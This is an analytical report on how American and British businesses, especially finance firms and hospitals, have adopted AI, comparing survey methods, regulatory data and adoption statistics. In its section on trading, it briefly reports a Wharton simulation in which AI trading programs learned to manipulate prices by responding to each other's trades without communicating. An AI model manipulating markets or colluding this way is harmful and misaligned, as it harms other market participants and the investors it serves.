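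| Sector | Firms, late 2025 | Firms, early May 2026 | Workers, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37 | 39.7 | 70 |
| Professional services | 33 | – | 62 |
| Finance and insurance | 30 | 33.9 | 63 |
| Real estate | 24 | – | 58 |
| Health care and social assistance | 20 | 21.9 | – |
| Wholesale trade | 13 | – | 48 |
| Manufacturing | 12 | – | 40 |
| Retail trade | – | 14 | – |
| Accommodation and food | 8 | – | 21 |
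| All | 18 | 19.8 | 41 |

The industries that use AI most are those where most people work at a screen. Healthcare is above average partly because restaurants, shops and factories pull the average down.

Allen suggests that healthcare may lag behind finance partly because drug makers and life sciences research firms are classified under other sectors. This probably changes the share of healthcare firms using AI only slightly, though, because each firm counts once and there are far more doctors' and dentists' offices than drug companies.

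In more recent surveys, about a quarter of healthcare businesses used AI. The share was 27.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, compared with 24.6% for all businesses. In the newest survey, for the two weeks to November 1, it was 25.3%, compared with 25.0% for all businesses. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

Small differences between single BTOS surveys mean little. Each survey gets about 20,000 responses, and if a tenth of them came from healthcare, chance alone could move the sector's rate by about two percentage points in either direction. Kent Applied therefore also averages the surveys over 12 weeks. This average shows AI use in healthcare growing, but slightly more slowly than elsewhere, with its lead over all businesses shrinking from 2.9 points around the end of 2025 to 1.8 points in the summer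 and early autumn of 2026.

No comparable ranking exists for Europe. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys enterprises with ten or more employees about AI every year, but the survey's standard coverage excludes health and finance.

### Growth since 2023 and the change of question

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to BTOS figures in Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. AI use in finance grew faster, from about 7% to 17% in the year to September 2025, based on Allen's growth figures.

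Healthcare started using AI later. According to Periop Leader (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum found that use was fairly flat until the end of 2024 and then rose rapidly, with the largest gains in outpatient care. Periop Leader gives the rate of change as 481.5%, which is a nearly sixfold rise if it refers to the share of businesses using AI.

All of these figures come from a question that the Census Bureau has since replaced. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Since November 17, 2025, it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". A dental practice that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

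The national rate jumped from about 10% under the old question to 17.3% in the first survey with the new one, a figure reported by EIG, a research group. Use had been growing by about four points a year, or a third of a point a month, so nearly all of the jump came from the wording. The bureau judged the change large enough to require a new time series, according to TechInformed. A growth rate from 2023 to 2026 therefore reflects both increased use and a broader definition of it.

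The new wording also changed the gaps between industries. Allen compares the two series for five large sectors. The smallest relative increase was in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and the largest was in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Many manufacturers presumably use AI in the office but not on the production line.

Healthcare is one of Allen's five sectors, so its increase must lie between those two. Its last rate under the old question was therefore between 8% and 14%. If the rate had risen nearly sixfold to that level, it would have started at about 1.4% to 2.4%, well below the national 3.7%.

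Ramp, a business payments company that publishes its own index of AI adoption, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question missed much of the use of AI. That criticism is fair if the aim is to count every firm that uses AI, but the bureau had meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The broader new question makes it harder to tell whether a clinic uses AI in medical care or only in its marketing.

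The wording changed again in October 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives the resulting question, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that the term used to be AI. The examples also changed from technical items, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to business uses, such as marketing, pricing and customer service, and none of the new ones is medical.

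Healthcare's rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with this wording, probably because the 27.6% was unusually high rather than because the wording changed. The bureau divides its sample into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks, so consecutive surveys reach different businesses. Healthcare's rate rose slightly within each of the first two groups asked the new question, from 23.5% twelve weeks earlier to 24.6% in the first and from 24.0% to 25.3% in the second.

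### Why adoption rates range from 20% to 88%

McKinsey found in its 2025 survey that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function. In its 2026 survey, the share was nearly nine in ten, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of adoption figures. That is more than four times the Census Bureau's rate for spring 2026.

Other surveys fall in between. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Allen uses the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which put similar questions to 1,032 American executives. Ramp counts the businesses in its payment data that paid for an AI product during the month.

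| Survey | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, early May 2026 | US employers that used AI in the last two weeks | 19.8% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
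| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Organizations in 97 countries that regularly use AI | nearly 90% |

Some of the spread arises because the surveys cover different organizations. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and BTOS covers them roughly in proportion. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Large firms use AI more, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees compared with 23.3% of those with one to four, according to Willison's averages of BTOS data for the summer and early autumn of 2026. A large firm also has more departments in which someone might use AI, and use in one department is enough for the firm to answer yes.

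Ramp's customers are not typical businesses either. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but this appears to be Ramp's figure, which covers only the firms in its data. Payment data also miss free tools and include unused subscriptions.

Weighting can produce very different rates from the same answers. Imagine a healthcare sector of 100 employers. Two are hospitals with 1,000 staff each, and the other 98 are clinics with 10 staff each, for a total of 2,980 workers. Both hospitals and 20 of the clinics use AI.

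- Counting employers, the adoption rate is 22 out of 100, or 22%.
- Weighting each employer by its staff, the rate is 2,200 out of 2,980, or 74%.
- If half the staff at those 22 employers use AI themselves, a survey of workers would find a rate of 37%.

In an industry with a few very large employers, a weighted rate can depend on a handful of answers. If one of the hospitals stopped using AI, the rate for employers would fall by one point, to 21%, but the weighted rate would fall to 40%.

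Weighting has a smaller effect in the real data, because most large firms in BTOS also say they don't use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The relative gap was wider in 2018, when fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, or just over 18% when weighted by employment (McElheran, *A.I. Adoption in America*, 2024).

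A rough calculation suggests that differences in firm size explain only a modest part of the gap between BTOS and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, although Allen thinks they probably explain a considerable share. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 27% of the Atlanta Fed's sample and 2% of the BTOS sample. If BTOS had the Atlanta Fed's mix of firm sizes, Willison's rates for each size would give an adoption rate of about 30%, compared with the Atlanta Fed's 69% before weighting by employment. Willison's rates are almost a year newer than the Atlanta Fed survey, so the calculation, if anything, overstates the effect of size.

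Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in the surveys' questions, who answers them and who chooses to take part. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, so a manager who would answer no to a general question about AI might recognize something on it. The BTOS question also covers only two weeks. In that survey, 17.9% of businesses said they had used AI in the past two weeks, while 22.6% said their employees had used it for work in the past six months, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

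Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than the person who fills in the Census Bureau's form. Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report it. About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents answer that they don't know. Even if all of their firms used AI, the late-2025 rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%.

The effect of nonresponse is harder to assess. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses answered BTOS during the winter of 2025–26. People who use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about AI, such as McKinsey's, than one about general business conditions. This would raise McKinsey's rate by an unknown amount.

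BTOS may miss some of the AI use it tries to measure. Firms whose workers use AI employ 41% of the workforce covered by BTOS, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey, 41% of workers say they use generative AI for their job. Both can be true only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI, which is implausible. The household survey can also reach government employees and the self-employed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Either many employers don't know that their staff use AI, or workers overstate their use.

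### Occasional and regular use

These rates all count light users as well as heavy ones. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a household survey. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of those aged 18 to 49 and 20% of those aged 50 and over had used it daily in the previous week.

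Firms' use of AI is often limited too. In the BTOS supplement, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. McKinsey's very high adoption rate could therefore include many firms that use AI only lightly.

Healthcare employers are slightly ahead of other employers in using AI, but healthcare workers report using it less at work than people in other occupations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes this gap in a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026. After adjustment for other differences between workers, the gap was widest for generating ideas, followed by administrative work.

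The two findings are compatible because a medical practice counts as a user even if only its manager uses AI, and much of healthcare is physical work with patients. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find the lowest use in personal service jobs and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people. They add that responsibility or liability may limit use in care. Business, finance and computing jobs are among those with the highest use.

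Finance therefore leads healthcare by both measures, but how healthcare compares with the average depends on which one is used. The share of employers better indicates how many practices and care providers have started using AI, while the share of workers better indicates how widely it is used in daily work. Neither measure distinguishes between uses such as reading scans and writing job advertisements, so surveys of hospitals and physicians include questions about particular tools.

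### Large companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, try to measure how deeply large companies use AI. They analyze 10-K filings, the annual reports that US-listed companies submit to the securities regulator, instead of surveying the companies. The law prohibits materially false statements in these filings, which gives companies a reason to be careful.

The researchers first extract every paragraph that contains a term from a list of AI keywords. They then give the paragraphs to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, and instruct it to reply with a single score from 1 to 5:

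1. The company mentions no AI use of its own, or mentions AI only as a risk or something competitors do.
2. It is exploring AI or making early, limited efforts.
3. It has built AI into specific products or processes but doesn't emphasize the financial effect.
4. It uses AI in production and expects savings or revenue from it.
5. AI is central to its strategy and finances, and is in use across the business.

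The researchers checked results by hand and refined the instructions. They found that 21% of companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two thirds of the high scorers.

The next table shows the 2025 results for healthcare and finance. The company counts follow from the published percentages.

| Industry group | Companies | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 or 5 |
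|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare equipment and services | 35 | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| Pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and life sciences | 25 | 24% | 64% | 12% |
| Banks | 13 | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Insurers | 23 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Diversified financial companies | 41 | 10% | 61% | 29% |

Health companies overall were slightly more likely than financial companies to score 4 or 5, at 14 of 60 (23%) compared with 15 of 77 (19%). Healthcare equipment and services companies appear to be far ahead of banks and insurers, the opposite of the BTOS ranking, but only one of the 13 banks (8%) scored 4 or 5, and three more would have closed the gap.

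The ranking also depends on which scores count as use. If a score of 3 counts, banks lead with 92%, followed by diversified financial companies with 90%, healthcare equipment and services with 83% and insurers with 70%.

The score partly measures how companies write about AI, so a company can use AI substantially and still score 3, the level the researchers call "pilot". One of their examples is Fiserv, a payments company that said it used AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention. It scored 3 because it didn't emphasize financial results. Banks that have run fraud models for years may not think the savings worth discussing in an annual report, while a device maker has good reason to promote a new AI product to investors.

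Across industries, the researchers found that their average score has a correlation of 0.76 with BTOS rates and 0.87 with Ramp's 2025 rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the scores can be used to distinguish software companies from food producers, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to rank banks against healthcare companies, whose scores are closer together.

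The study's healthcare group also differs from the one in BTOS because it includes device makers and health insurers, which BTOS puts in other sectors, and has no small medical practices. The study therefore doesn't contradict BTOS. It suggests that the largest health companies may be about as far along in adopting AI as the largest financial ones, even though the average medical practice is well behind the average finance firm.

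### Do industries with more AI investment use more AI?

Comparing healthcare with finance suggests that more investment in AI doesn't go with more use of it. Healthcare attracts about three times as much private AI investment as finance by Stanford HAI's count, which includes drug developers, but finance firms are about one and a half times as likely as healthcare employers to use AI.

The difference in investment partly reflects the size of the industries. Healthcare and social assistance employs more than three times as many Americans as finance and insurance, so investment per worker is roughly equal. Much of the healthcare investment also goes to AI for drug discovery, and BTOS counts most users of that AI outside the healthcare sector. Stanford HAI's medical and healthcare category alone raised about 30% more than finance in total, but much less per worker.

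The information sector has the highest rate of AI use and probably the most investment. This is weak evidence that investment leads to use, because many of the companies that raise money belong to the sector. A startup that develops language models would count as both a recipient of investment and a user of AI.

Trends over time don't show a clear link between funding and use either. By PitchBook's count, funding for AI in financial services fell by 46% in the year to June 2025, while the share of finance firms using AI more than doubled in the year to September. In healthcare, AI use took off only in 2025, when venture funding was still a fifth below its 2021 peak, according to the OECD's figures. Investment may take several years to affect use, since startups first have to build and sell products. But general-purpose models were also improving quickly in 2025, and clinics could use those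 without going through a healthcare startup.

Yu and colleagues looked at a different kind of investment, companies' own capital expenditure, and found no significant link with their AI scores. They suggest that most companies rent AI through cloud services instead of building the infrastructure themselves. If so, money invested in a few model developers and data centers can raise AI use in every industry, and an industry's own AI funding may be a poor indicator of how much AI it uses.

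The existing data can't answer the question. Investment trackers and the Census Bureau define industries differently, and the investment totals are worldwide, while the BTOS rates cover only the United States. The BTOS series also has a break in November 2025, when its question changed, with about two years of data before the change and one year after. A reliable answer would require data on AI spending by industry, including subscriptions and in-house work, for the same employers over several years.

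## How has finance taken up AI?

Most large banks and insurers use AI. They used it to detect fraud and assess borrowers long before ChatGPT came out, and since 2024 they have added many generative tools, mainly for their own staff. Few let these tools make decisions about customers or trades. The best evidence comes from financial regulators, who ask what firms use AI for and how much each system matters. BTOS shows only that about a third of American finance employers use AI.

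### Regulators' surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed British financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Insurers had the highest rate, at 95%, followed by international banks at 94%. This ranking means little because the sample included only 19 insurers and 18 international banks, and all but one firm in each group used AI.

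Firms also reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of uses as high in materiality and 62% as low. Materiality measures how much a system matters to the business, for example because it affects many customers or could threaten the firm's solvency.

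The regulators published the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The results in the table come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | – | 118 | 196 |
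| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Systems used in operations and IT | – | 22% | 31% |
| Systems with high materiality | – | 16% | 7% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution that the surveys differ in scope and in who answered, so part of the rise from 75% to 86% may come from the change in respondents.

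High-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7% of the total even though their number rose, so the total must have more than doubled. The number of respondents grew by only two thirds, so the average firm reported more systems than before, most of them minor. The number of high-materiality systems per firm may have risen or fallen.

Generative AI made up 56% of systems in 2026. The closest figure for 2024 is 17%, for foundation models. The two categories differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a large increase.

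More than 85% of the large euro-area banks under European supervision use AI, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board. The British figure is similar, but the British survey also includes small firms. There is less evidence for other regions. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

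### The older uses

Fraud detection, credit scoring, checks for money laundering and automated trading all predate generative AI. Many of them run on gradient boosting, a method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It works well on tables of numbers such as payment records. In 2024 it accounted for 32% of the AI uses British firms reported, compared with 10% for transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

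Fraud detection pays by preventing losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent, with an average loss of $200. A model scores each payment in a fraction of a second, and the bank blocks the 2,000 with the highest scores. If 400 of those are fraudulent, the bank avoids $80,000 of losses a day. The other 1,600 are legitimate. If blocking each of them costs the bank $10 in phone calls and lost business, the bank still saves $64,000 a day before the model's running costs. Customers usually report fraud within weeks, so the bank soon learns which payments it misjudged and can retrain the model. The bank also keeps the savings, which is less often true of a hospital that buys AI.

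More accurate **credit scoring** makes lenders money by letting them refuse some applicants who would have defaulted and accept others whom a cruder model would have turned down. Lenders get feedback more slowly than in fraud detection, because a borrower may take years to default. The feedback is also incomplete, since lenders don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

In **checks for money laundering**, AI mostly saves staff time. The law requires banks to look for suspicious transactions and report them. Simple rules, such as flagging every large cash deposit, produce long lists of alerts that investigators mostly dismiss. A model can rank the alerts so that investigators start with the most suspicious. It may also reduce the risk of a fine, but banks can't easily tell how well it works because they seldom hear whether a customer they reported was guilty.

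**Trading** programs look for small, predictable price movements, or split a large order into pieces so that it moves the price less. The gain on each trade is tiny, so the programs need many trades to cover their cost. Programs have placed orders automatically for decades. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times article. This presumably refers to newer AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

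Trading programs may affect each other, which is one reason for caution. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which AI programs learned to manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so this is evidence only that the problem can occur.

### The newer uses

Banks now use generative AI mainly for IT operations, legal and document work, and dealing with customers, according to Machado. Programmers use it to write and test code, lawyers use it to compare contracts with the bank's standard terms, and call-center workers use it to find the right policy while a customer waits.

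These tools save working time, which is harder to turn into profit than preventing fraud. If a coding assistant saves each of 1,000 programmers two hours a week, the bank gains the equivalent of about 50 programmers. Its costs fall only if it employs fewer people or hires fewer than it would have without the tool. If it does neither, the return depends on what the programmers do with the extra time.

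Financial firms use both older and newer kinds of AI in customer service. Bank of America launched its chatbot, Erica, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Early bank chatbots recognized a limited set of requests, such as checking a balance, and gave prepared answers. Generative chatbots can write new answers, so they can make things up. In the 2026 British survey, 16% of firms used AI agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year.

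### How much firms let AI decide

The 2026 survey asked about AI agents in detail, and 105 firms answered those questions. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report several levels of autonomy, as DIGIT explains:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
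| Act by themselves, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

In 2024, financial firms reported that more than half of their AI uses involved automated decisions. A fraud model, for example, has to accept or block a card payment before a person could review it. Banks probably trust these older models more than AI agents because each model does one narrow task and banks have measured its errors for years. An agent that can read emails, open accounts and move money can fail in many more ways, and few banks have a similar record of its errors.

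### Large and small firms

The median British firm reported nine uses of AI in 2024, while the median was 39 for large British banks and 49 for international banks. According to Wraight, ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems in 2026, and almost half of the firms had ten or fewer systems each.

Percentages of systems therefore reflect a few large institutions more than the typical firm. If those ten firms each registered a hundred new chatbots for staff, generative AI's share of systems could jump without any change at the other 186.

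A bank's size affects how it adopts AI because much of the cost of a model is fixed. Suppose a fraud model costs $5 million a year to build, check and maintain. A bank with 20 million customers would pay 25 cents per customer, while one with 200,000 would pay $25. The smaller bank will probably buy fraud detection from a supplier instead, perhaps as part of its card-processing contract, and may not think to report it as AI.

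Large American financial companies haven't necessarily adopted AI deeply either. Yu and colleagues scored 13 banks, 23 insurers and 41 diversified financial companies for 2025. Only three, all diversified financial companies, reached the top level, at which AI is central to a company's strategy and finances.

### Rules on models

A bank can lose money if a model is wrong or is used for a problem it wasn't built for. Regulators call this model risk. To manage it, developers test a new model, other staff check the reasoning behind it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and the bank monitors it for as long as it is in use.

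This process suits a credit model, which gives each borrower a probability of default that the bank can later check. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because a customer's question can have many acceptable answers and a supplier can change the underlying model at any time.

In April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticize a bank for not following it. It leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

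American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to settle many questions about AI agents on their own. This could speed up adoption, because banks have fewer formal expectations to meet, or slow it down, because they can't be sure what examiners will accept later. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI before deciding what else to do.

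Firms in Britain told regulators in late 2025 that cautious risk departments and traditional ways of checking models were slowing AI projects, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that firms at similar meetings saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. These positions are compatible if the firms want clearer advice on applying the existing principles rather than new rules.

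AI from outside suppliers causes most of the difficulty. Only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they had deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build. Most firms (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and just over half had trouble applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models. A bank that rents a language model usually can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't do all the checks it would do on its own credit model.

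DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

Many firms depend on the same suppliers, a problem no single bank can solve. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported in 2026. The British Treasury has designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical suppliers. Financial regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026, but banks remain responsible for their own checks.

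### Rules on lending

Lending decisions face additional rules because they can seriously harm individuals. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. A low score from a model isn't a specific reason, so the lender has to work out which facts lowered the score, such as missed payments or a short credit history.

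In 2024, 81% of the British firms that used AI had some method of explaining its results. One common method, Shapley values, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by comparing predictions across many combinations of inputs. It suits a credit model with 50 numerical inputs but is much less useful for a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, because there is no short list of inputs to compare.

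Removing race from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs, such as address, can be closely related to race. Machado points out that bias can also be a financial risk. If past lending decisions were biased, a model trained on them may misjudge how likely some groups are to default, and the bank will misprice its loans.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. This helps explain why banks can be quick to automate fraud checks but hesitate to let a new kind of model decide who gets a mortgage.

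### Spending that venture figures miss

AI companies in fintech and accounting received only 2.6% of private AI investment in 2025. This figure is a poor measure of what financial firms spend on AI, because large banks pay for it from their own technology budgets.

JPMorgan Chase planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI, or roughly 11% of that budget. By Stanford HAI's count, the bank's AI spending equaled more than a fifth of that year's worldwide private investment in fintech and accounting AI.

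Other banks give less detail. Bank of America said in an April 2025 press release that it spent $13 billion a year on technology, including $4 billion on new projects, but it didn't give AI's share. Even JPMorgan's figure depends on what the bank counts as AI, such as whether the bank includes the cost of maintaining a ten-year-old fraud model.

The British survey suggests that firms often build AI systems in-house. If 39% of systems came from outside suppliers in 2026, firms must have developed about 61% themselves, although some probably use rented language models. These percentages are shares of systems, so they don't show how banks divide their budgets.

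### What AI has achieved in finance

The best-measured results are in lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared an algorithm with human underwriters in a randomized experiment in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had default rates about 7% lower. Random assignment makes this strong evidence for the lending they studied, but a mortgage bank might not gain as much.

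In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared simple statistical models with machine learning, using records of American mortgages. Machine learning predicted defaults more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers would have been less likely than others to benefit from a switch to it. The researchers estimated what lenders would have done with past applications rather than observing the effects of a bank switching models.

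There is less evidence on generative AI, and the broad studies don't report separate results for finance. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives across all industries, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Yu and colleagues found higher profit margins at the large companies that used AI most deeply, but this may be because profitable companies have more money to spend on AI. They found no link between depth of AI use and revenue per employee.

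Banks' own claims are more impressive. Dimon said JPMorgan spent roughly $2 billion a year on AI and saved about the same amount. Bank of America reported that an AI assistant for employees had more than halved calls to its IT help desk, and that programmers using AI were over 20% more efficient. Outsiders can't check these figures, and to calculate such savings a bank has to estimate what the work would have cost without AI.

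In 2024, regulators asked British financial firms to rate AI's benefits on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was slightly below medium, and firms expected it to be slightly above medium in three years. They saw the largest benefits in data analysis, cybersecurity, and fighting fraud and money laundering, and expected the largest improvements in efficiency and costs.

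## Which hospitals, practices and clinicians use AI?

About four in five American hospitals used AI in 2025, and almost three quarters of American physicians used it in early 2026. Hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system, or that buy their electronic health record (EHR) from Epic, are much more likely to use AI than other hospitals. Many clinicians also use AI at work even though, as far as they know, their employer has not adopted it.

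### How many hospitals use AI

The best figures come from a survey on information technology that the American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends to hospitals every year. The latest published results cover April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. The share was 77% for generative AI and 69% for predictive AI, which estimates how likely something is to happen, such as a patient falling or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. (The article's text gives 66% for predictive AI in one place, but that is the share of hospitals using both kinds.)

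Only 55% of hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to match all American hospitals in size, ownership, region and several other respects, but hospitals keen on technology may still have been more willing to reply. The true rate could therefore be lower than the estimate. Even if none of the hospitals that didn't respond used AI, the national rate would still be above 40%.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) defines AI broadly. It asks whether the hospital "currently uses" machine learning models, other predictive models or generative AI. The other predictive models include APACHE IV, a statistical formula that estimates an intensive care patient's risk of death, so a hospital that uses only such a formula counts as an AI user. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*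 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 52% of hospitals had machine learning in their EHR in 2024, while 16% had only the older kind of predictive model. Nearly a quarter of the hospitals with predictive AI in their EHR would therefore be excluded if only machine learning counted.

The table shows the percentage of hospitals using each kind of AI. The 2023 figure comes from a University of Minnesota news article, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025).

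| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI in the EHR | 65 | 71 | 57 |
| Generative AI in the EHR | – | 31.5 | 61 |
| Predictive AI, in the EHR or elsewhere | – | – | 69 |
| Generative AI, in the EHR or elsewhere | – | – | 77 |

The share of hospitals using generative AI within the EHR almost doubled in a year, from 31% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues say use more than doubled, but their 2025 figure of 77% includes AI outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure left out. Adoption within the EHR was only slightly higher than hospitals had planned, although Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded" those plans. In 2024, a further 25% of hospitals expected to start using generative AI in their EHR within a year, which would have brought the total to 56%.

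In both 2024 and 2025, about three quarters of hospitals used predictive AI somewhere, judging by their answers about particular uses. Answers to the general question about predictive AI appear to show a decline, but that question changed. In 2024 it covered models whose results appear in the EHR or in an app that opens from it. The 2025 survey asked separately about AI inside and outside the EHR, and some hospitals probably counted those apps as outside it.

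The changed question may also exaggerate generative AI's lead. Of the 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 analysis, 1,758 named at least one use of generative AI and 1,712 named at least one use of predictive AI, a gap of about two percentage points, compared with eight in the headline figures. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks about AI again in its 2026 questionnaire, which should make the trend clearer.

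### How widely each hospital uses it

Hospitals that use AI reported an average of nine uses from a list of 16. The most common were ambient documentation, reported by 73% of all hospitals, and predicting inpatients' risks, reported by 70%. Hospitals answered yes or no for each use, and small trials counted as a yes.

Surveys of AI use at scale find much lower adoption. Deloitte's 2026 outlook reported that about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and only 2% did so across the whole organization, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The same article shows how much billing figures depend on the wording of the survey question. In one survey of finance leaders, 80% of health systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for billing and collections in 2025, while a later survey found that 37% were using it.

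A smaller survey suggests that adoption kept growing in 2026. The market research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed executives at 120 health systems and found that 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. Both rates are below the hospital association's 81% for 2025, so the firm may define AI more narrowly or have reached different kinds of organizations. Its survey is more useful for showing that adoption grew than for estimating how many health systems use AI.

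### Which hospitals are ahead

The gaps between hospitals are clearest in the 2024 survey. The table gives Everson and colleagues' figures for generative AI in the EHR, as percentages of each group. Small hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and large ones have at least 400.

| Type of hospital | Used it in 2024 | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| Small | 26.8 | 18.8 |
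| Major teaching hospital | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Nonteaching | 25.9 | 20.0 |
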